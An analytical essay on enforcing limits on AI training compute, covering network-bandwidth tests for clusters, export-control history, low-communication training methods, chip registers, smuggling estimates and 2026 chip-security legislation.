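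An update contains one number per parameter. With 16-bit numbers, the update for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes (GB). Engineers usually state network speeds in bits, of which there are eight to a byte. At 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), sending the update takes:

> (100 × 10^9 × 16 bits) ÷ (25 × 10^9 bits per second) = 64 seconds

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Meta used groups of 128 H100s for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. An update was about 812 GB, so each group had to send and receive about 131 GB per second to finish the exchange within a step. Over a 25 Gbit/s link, one exchange would take more than four minutes, leaving the chips idle about 98 per cent of the time.

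Home internet connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 million bits per second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek-V3 needs less arithmetic because each token uses only a small part of the model, but the groups must still share updates for all 671 billion parameters.

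The connection speed a run needs depends on the size of the model and the length of each step, not on the total number of operations. A model with 8 billion parameters has an update of 16 GB, which takes about five seconds to send at 25 Gbit/s. A long run with a small model can involve as many operations as a short run with a large one, so bandwidth is a poor guide to the size of a run, even with ordinary methods.

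### Three uses of bandwidth in rules

A rule can treat bandwidth as a property of a chip, as a test of whether machines form one cluster, or as a cap that inspectors impose inside a data centre.

| Use | Example | Figure | In Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of a chip | US export rule of October 2022 | 600 GB per second | 4,800 |
| Test for a cluster | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 100 Gbit/s | 100 |
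| Test for a cluster | MIRI draft | 25 Gbit/s | 25 |
| Cap inside a data centre | Scher and Thiergart's example | 125 kilobytes per second | 0.001 |

These figures measure different things. A chip's bandwidth includes its links to other chips in the same server, a cluster test concerns links between separate machines, and the cap in the last row applies to a group of 128 chips.

The two cluster tests also treat connection speed differently. The US order required fast links as well as high capacity and a shared data centre, so it excluded machines with slower links, however powerful they were together. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues count chips as a cluster if they are physically close, networked for shared work, or in machines with a total bandwidth above 25 Gbit/s between them. A large cluster in one building is therefore covered even if its links are slow, and the speed test matters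 only for machines in different places.

Connections inside an AI data centre would easily meet either speed test. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that a cabinet of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips has 72 external network ports, each running at 400 Gbit/s. One port exceeds both thresholds.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. That is a sensible way to protect hobbyists, but it does not establish that training is impractical at lower speeds. The draft also leaves open whether bandwidth means the equipment's capacity or its actual traffic. An inspector can determine capacity from the switches and cables, but only traffic, which has to be metered, can show whether two sites are working together.

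### The export-control case

The United States has tried using bandwidth to decide which individual chips to restrict. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 GB per second in total. NVIDIA's A100 met both criteria, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second.

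A manufacturer could stay outside the rule by lowering either figure. NVIDIA lowered the link speed on two chips, the A800 and the H800, which made both legal to export. The A800 had the A100's arithmetic performance but links of 400 GB per second. The H800 also had links of 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100 it was based on.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Its technical report describes how engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The H800's slower links may have made training longer and harder, but DeepSeek still produced a near-frontier model.

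In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed criterion. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the rule covered the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by chip area. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. BIS said this was meant to keep buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

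The rules later covered bandwidth again, mainly memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB per second for each square millimetre. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20, another chip made for China, and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20's arithmetic performance was below the 2023 limits, but it had fast memory, and its links ran at 900 GB per second.

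A January 2026 rule again combined performance and memory, this time to relax the controls. BIS would consider exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB per second. A chip must be under both limits to qualify, so a manufacturer can't qualify a chip that exceeds both by lowering only one figure.

The 2022 export rule failed because it covered only chips that met both criteria, and manufacturers could drop below one of them with little loss. Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster had the same structure. MIRI's draft avoids this problem because meeting any one of its tests is enough. But a ban would be harder to enforce than export controls, which dealt with a few manufacturers that openly designed new products to comply. A ban would also have to cover millions of chips that already exist.

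### Training with rare exchanges

Low-communication training reduces how often groups of chips share their work. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
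3. The groups average these differences and use the average to update a shared model.
4. Each group takes the new shared parameters and begins again.

For M groups, the average is:

> shared difference = (1 ÷ M) × sum over groups of (parameters at last exchange − parameters now)

If the groups train for 100 steps between exchanges, they exchange data a hundredth as often. Epoch AI reports that the original researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Other published methods shrink each update by rounding its numbers or leaving out the least important ones, or send it in parts while the chips keep training.

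The groups' copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. Extending that trend suggests that a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as many operations as a centralised run to produce an equally good model, though this is a long extrapolation from eight groups.

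Newer results are more favourable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method that lets the groups train without waiting for one another. A central program collects whatever updates have arrived and sends back new parameters. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 with ordinary training. The method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

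By the usual formula, that comparison took about 3 × 10^22 operations, a thirtieth of MIRI's limit of 10^24 for a run. The experiments therefore do not show that the method works equally well at the limit, although the Google team found that it performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

Google's main aim was reliability. In very large clusters, some chip is nearly always failing, and in ordinary training a single failure can stall all the others. The team simulated failures among 1.2 million chips. Ordinary training, even when it could continue on fewer chips, did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the new method. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt low-communication training even inside one data centre with fast links. If they do, monitors will learn less from slow links, because separate groups of chips will be normal in large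 training runs.

### How large have these runs become?

Two kinds of project train models across several sites, and they pose different problems for enforcement. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" only for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for a run on computers that many people contribute, with no central coordinator.

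The largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI. They included the runs for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, and Consilience 40B, from Nous Research. The largest centralised runs were about 1,000 times bigger. INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as a conventional model trained with similar compute, which suggests that training over the internet reduced quality only modestly.

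Internet-wide training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had been growing fivefold. If both rates held, internet-wide runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but does not expect these projects to assemble enough chips. It estimates that they could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold in computing speed, based on comparisons with the Bitcoin network and Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins.

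This forecast is reassuring for a limit that follows the frontier, but much less so for one fixed far below it. The largest runs over the internet had already used more than half of the 10^24 operations that MIRI would allow. The largest active network Epoch AI found was performing 9 × 10^17 operations per second, enough to reach 10^24 in 13 days. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twenty times the limit.

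Authorities could easily find these projects, which recruit contributors in public, but stopping them may be harder. In the fully decentralised design that some developers are working towards, machines join without approval and the network reorganises itself when some drop out. Kryś and colleagues point out that a government would have no obvious person or place to act against in such a run. No project had achieved full decentralisation when they wrote, so for now an order to halt can still go to the company that coordinates the run.

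### One run across several sites

Large companies do not need low-communication methods to train across several sites, because they can buy fast connections. Google split its Gemini 2.5 training run among nearby data centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI also worked out the requirements for a much larger run on a hypothetical network that joins 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each step takes just under five seconds. To keep the delay below 5 per cent of that time, the sites must exchange updates in a quarter of a second. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is the larger requirement, because neighbouring sites need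 a connection of 6 million Gbit/s. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

MIRI's 25 Gbit/s test would correctly treat the 23 sites as one cluster, although they are in different states, because the links between them run at 240,000 times the threshold speed. A definition based only on physical closeness would miss the connection. Dedicated cable also leaves evidence, because somebody has to lay it and get permits for the route.

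The test is much less reliable for slow connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from MIRI, finds that sites below the proposed size limit could jointly exceed the limits on training runs. The 16-chip cap delays a forbidden run by two years only if each cluster works alone.

Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes where the computing happens but does not reduce how much a developer needs. Any loss of efficiency increases the number of chips required. With a sixfold penalty, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model no better than ordinary training produces with 1.7 × 10^23. To train the same model in the same time, a developer would need six times as many chips, and would have to buy, power and maintain them all. Controls on who can obtain chips therefore still work against this kind of training, and a register of chips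 could show how many are missing.

The reply is sound, but it is only partly reassuring for a long ban. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third each year, they would cancel a sixfold penalty in about 20 months. The penalty may also be less than sixfold, since Google found almost none with eight groups.

Rule-writers have few good ways to fix the speed test itself. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection. Infrequent transfers give providers less of a pattern to find, and Kryś and colleagues note that cloud companies would have to share information to recognise a training run split among them. Barnett's other suggestions include a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, a limit on their memory, and intelligence work. He also suggests restricting research on distributed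 training, which could slow further improvements, although the basic methods are already public.

Some researchers are more pessimistic. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training now works with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Ansari also cites Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute in general would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Mueller's objection is strongest against a rule that tries to cover every computer, and weaker while dangerous training still needs large numbers of specialised chips.

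### Slowing the links inside a data centre

Inspectors with access to a data centre could limit bandwidth instead of measuring it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The operator could then run existing models but could not efficiently combine the pods to train a new one.

Connection speed can define a cluster because serving a text model involves sending far less data than training one. A token takes at most 17 bits, while a training update for Llama 3.1 405B contains 405 billion 16-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 H100s needs 85 kilobytes per second to receive text and 131 gigabytes per second for ordinary training, about 1.5 million times as much.

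They then allow for low-communication training. If updates were 100 times smaller and the pods exchanged them 100 times less often, training would still need about 13 megabytes per second, roughly 150 times what serving needs. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second. At that speed, each compressed exchange would take 18 hours, but training would need to complete one about every ten minutes.

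Pipeline parallelism instead puts some of a model's layers in each pod and passes intermediate results between pods. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the cap would make training this way about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama, even with intermediate results compressed a hundredfold.

The proposal's numbers are illustrations. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the network would have to run without the cap at agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would need to check what passed through. Models that produce images or video might also need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

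Reinforcement learning exposes a more serious weakness, because producing rollouts is text generation, which the cap is designed to permit. In the decentralised post-training of INTELLECT-2, the machines that produced rollouts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI. A cap between pods would not affect most of that work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that synthetic data poses the same problem.

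Enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's would also require smaller pods. At 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations on their own in about three months. Pods of 16 would take two years. Scher and Thiergart took their speeds for serving Llama from a 16-chip system, so pods that small can run a large model, though perhaps less efficiently.

Inspectors could begin with simple equipment. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a suitable system in less than two years by downgrading existing links, with physical inspections and cameras to confirm that no other connections exist. The operator would not have to reveal any code.

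Controls built into the hardware would need fewer visits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only with the other chips in its pod. This is simple, but chips in large clusters break regularly, so the design needs a secure way to replace them. With an "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks how many others it may connect to. A regulator could change the limit remotely, but an attacker might try to do the same.

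Nobody has settled where to put such a control. A chip or network switch can identify only its immediate neighbours, while the software that manages a whole cluster is easier to tamper with. Encrypting the data sent between chips might help, because a regulator could restrict who receives the keys. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues think the fast links between chips would need it too. They also warn that an attacker might have to compromise only a few devices to connect separate groups of chips, whereas some other hardware controls would require tampering with every chip.

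### Fast links and slow links

A treaty could use two thresholds, one for treating machines as connected and a much lower one for accepting that they are separate. A link above 25 Gbit/s is a good reason to count two sites as one cluster. A slower link does not show that the sites are independent, because the low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's example needs only about 0.1 Gbit/s.

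The higher threshold cannot be lowered to 0.1 Gbit/s for everyone. Many ordinary internet connections are that fast, so the rule would count millions of unrelated computers as one cluster. The lower threshold should apply only to owners who want inspectors to treat their chips as separate clusters, for example to comply with an absolute cap on cluster size. These owners would have to accept a physical limit that keeps the links between the clusters too slow for any known training method.

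Someone has to find out what the machines are doing at sites between the two thresholds. MIRI's draft already requires owners to list the connections in their declared clusters, so inspectors could start with those lists. An automated monitor could compare them with the 25 Gbit/s threshold and detect traffic above an imposed cap. But the speed of an ordinary, uncapped internet connection between two sites would not show whether they were training one model together.

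## Is it enough to count chips?

A monitor can count chips without deciding which machines belong together. A chip counts the same whether it is in a large data centre, at one of fifty small sites, or in a warehouse, where it uses no power and gives off no heat that a satellite could detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to find secret data centres, partly because training can now span many sites and because very few companies make AI chips.

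### A narrow supply chain

NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the processor in most AI chips.

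Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record most new AI chips, which are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also limit yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

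Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, but warns that it would become much harder if the supply chain spread out. Ansari thinks the opportunity is shrinking and may last only about as long as engineers need to develop the monitoring hardware.

### Following a chip

Under MIRI's draft, the authorities would follow a new chip through five stages:

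1. At the factory, inspectors monitor the production of the memory and the processor, then testing, packaging and assembly. Each finished chip goes on the register.
2. When a company sells the chip, the treaty's technical body authorises and records the sale. It normally approves sales to member countries and refuses sales to anyone else.
3. Anyone who wants to move the chip needs the notice and approval described earlier, and inspectors may watch the move.
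4. When the chip arrives, inspectors check it against the site's entry in the register.
5. When the chip breaks or its owner no longer needs it, it stays on the register until the technical body has certified its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission.

A monitor can then compare the chips at a site with the number that the records imply:

> missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destructions − chips found

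Suppose a site begins a quarter with 10,000 H100s, receives 1,200, sends away 300 and destroys 100. It should have 10,800. If inspectors find 10,720, 80 are missing, enough for five clusters at MIRI's cap of 16. Inspectors can identify the missing chips by serial number and question whoever last handled them.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 16 of 10,000 chips were missing, looking for about 1,900 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip with 95 per cent probability, by the audit formula given earlier.

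A program can easily do the subtraction, but clerical errors would set off many false alarms. If one entry in a thousand were wrong in a register of 20 million chips, 20,000 would seem to be missing or in the wrong place. A discrepancy is therefore a good reason for a recount. It becomes much stronger evidence of a violation if it remains after the recount, or if the owner refuses to allow one.

The draft has a gap in how it covers small groups of chips. It requires countries to register only clusters above the cap, and to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and gathering of other chips. Scher and colleagues do not expect many of these to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. But inspectors cannot use the register to detect that an unlisted chip is missing. This is mainly a problem for chips that people already own when the treaty begins, because inspectors would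 track newer chips from the factory onward.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors do almost the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This kind of accounting is therefore practical worldwide, at least in countries that admit inspectors.

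Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because each chip is a single object with a serial number. Inspectors can count chips, and the count should match the records exactly. Nuclear material often passes through a plant as powder or liquid, so inspectors have to measure it, and small measurement errors add up.

In other respects, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Nuclear material emits radiation that instruments can detect, while a chip in storage emits nothing. Nuclear material also changes with use. Uranium fuel that has been in a reactor contains plutonium, for example, so a sample can reveal its history. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer questions. A customer can also use a chip in another country over the internet, which nobody can do with uranium.

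The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls as algorithms improve. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is more stable because it depends on physics.

### Why a raw count misleads

Chips differ greatly in speed. NVIDIA's GB200 cabinet holds 72 processors, which can together perform about 180,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the company's published specifications. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives:

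> 180,000 ÷ 990 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

The table repeats the calculation for 72 chips of each of three other types, again using NVIDIA's specifications. The last column divides their total memory by the 80 gigabytes (GB) of an H100.

| 72 chips of one type | H100-equivalents by speed | Total memory | H100-equivalents by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 cabinet | 182 | 13,400 GB | 168 |
| H100 | 72 | 5,760 GB | 72 |
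| A100, 80 GB version | 23 | 5,760 GB | 72 |
| GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card | 24 | 1,728 GB | 22 |

An owner who replaced 1,000 A100s with 1,000 of the GB200's processors would have the same number of chips but eight times the computing speed. The word "chip" is also ambiguous, because each processor in the cabinet joins two pieces of silicon. Under a rule that doesn't define the word, the cabinet could count as either 72 chips or 144.

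A limit on the number of chips would therefore encourage owners to buy the fastest ones. A register that lists the type of every chip avoids this, because a program can look up each type's speed and add up the total. The count is then a way to measure computing capacity, and the limit itself is in H100-equivalents, as in MIRI's draft.

### Speed or memory?

Scher and colleagues weighted chips by speed because they thought other properties, including memory, mattered less for training. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit. Under the new definition, a cluster must be registered if it is faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the combined total of 16 H100s.

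Older chips can have a lot of memory for their speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the example of 50 A100s, which are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. The original definition would not have required them to be registered. Memory limits the size of the model a group of chips can hold, so it affects how useful a small site would be in a training run spread over many sites.

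MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware, and that the project would need five times as many sites. More sites mean more staff who might report it. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Memory also matters for running finished models. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of inference capacity that compares chips by their memory, their speed, and the links between them. A memory limit therefore directly restricts the size of existing models that people can run on unregistered chips, while a speed limit does so only indirectly.

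The new limit would burden some owners of newer chips. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory (141 GB), so ten H200s exceed the limit. A laboratory with two ordinary eight-chip H200 servers would have to register them, while one with two H100 servers would not. Inspectors also cannot work out memory from sales figures alone, because NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together. Epoch AI had to estimate the split from six public data points.

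Weighting chips by memory alone would be no better, since it would treat 72 A100s as equal to 72 H100s, even though the H100s are more than three times as fast. MIRI's rule avoids this by covering a cluster that exceeds either limit, but it needs clearer wording on gaming cards. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which the RTX 4090 lacks, while the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could include the card's ordinary graphics memory.

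### How many chips are there?

The world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City. According to the newsletter *Weekly*, the New York Times reported in July that Epoch AI had counted about 20 million chips in data centres, and said the number would double roughly every nine months. The first figure is in H100 equivalents and the second is a count of chips, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

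These numbers are estimates and do not come from a register. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of capacity. It leaves out smaller makers, and its NVIDIA figures leave out gaming cards, although three RTX 4090s are about as fast as one H100. The estimates are good enough for planning a register, but an inspector could not use them to prove that a particular country had hidden 10,000 chips.

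Any register would also have to keep up with production. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through one supplier, Broadcom, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about an eighth of the January estimate for the whole world.

Chips are easier to count because they are concentrated in a few places. Barnett says relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. A few customers also use much of the capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would register most chips quickly if they started with the largest clusters. Their projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a mathematical pattern fitted to data on known supercomputers, so it is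 less reliable for small or secret clusters.

Registering most chips may still leave too many unregistered. If inspectors registered 99 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 150,000. Running together at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than two hours, or 10^26 in about eight days.

One objection to searching for old chips is that new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. If the stock doubled every nine months, today's chips would make up a sixteenth of the total after three years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. They are right, because a hidden cluster has the same computing power however many chips exist elsewhere.

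If a ban failed to slow algorithmic progress, its enforcers could not rely on untracked chips wearing out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a chip that lasted three years would by then be as useful for training as 27 chips of the same type are today.

### Smuggled chips and China's own

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is roughly 1 to 7 per cent of Epoch AI's January estimate of the world stock.

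Criminal investigations offer a partial check on the smuggling estimate. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 per H100, eight $100 million deals would account for about 26,000 chips, and a $2 billion case would add at most 64,000. These cases fit the lower end of the estimate better than the upper end, but they reveal little about smugglers who haven't been caught.

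Smuggled chips are hard to register because sales records end with a buyer who no longer has them. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring repair shops and informal dealers, running sting operations, and paying people to hand over chips, including broken ones.

China's own output is harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests China's largest domestic projects are still relatively small, but the national total cannot be estimated from one site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. NVIDIA's sales records would not include chips made by Chinese companies, so a complete register would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

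### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can verify a chip's location with the visits and cameras described earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes how a chip could report its location electronically. A server in a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

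> distance ≤ ½ × reply time × speed of light

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers can narrow the area further. The method can show that a chip is still in Texas, but it cannot identify the building. Governments might find it easier to accept because it would reveal less about sensitive sites.

A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so the method cannot distinguish a stored chip from a hidden one. In either case, an inspector would have to look for the chip. The secret key also needs strong protection, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

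Scher and colleagues say a software update could add location tracking to existing chips, but owners could refuse to install it, and it would not stop a determined state. They hope engineers could fit secure monitoring hardware to existing chips in one to two years once the technology is ready, if inspectors already know where the chips are. Electronic tracking may therefore replace some later visits, but probably not the initial search.

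### Chip-security laws in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill on diverted chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable, citing a release from the committee behind the bill, says the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts existing security practices. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user.

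Support for the bill grew in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The other, the Match Act, would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

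On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measures had changed little in the final negotiations. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the proposals as requiring location trackers on some chips, so it remains unclear how strict the tracking would be.

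A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May and went to the House. It would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information.

These measures target exports, and their supporters mainly want to know which country a chip has reached. A ban on AGI would also need to cover chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes for itself. Even so, location checks that worked for exports would give treaty inspectors a tested method and a partial set of records.

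### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect inventory does not show what the chips are used for. A site with 10,000 H100s has the same entry in a register whether it is running a model for customers, training a new one or leaving the chips idle. To find out how much training took place, inspectors need the chip-hour accounts described earlier.

A register of owners also does not identify the people using the chips, who may be renting them from another country. According to The Korea Times, the White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act that target Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centres. A location check on those chips would correctly show that they were outside China.
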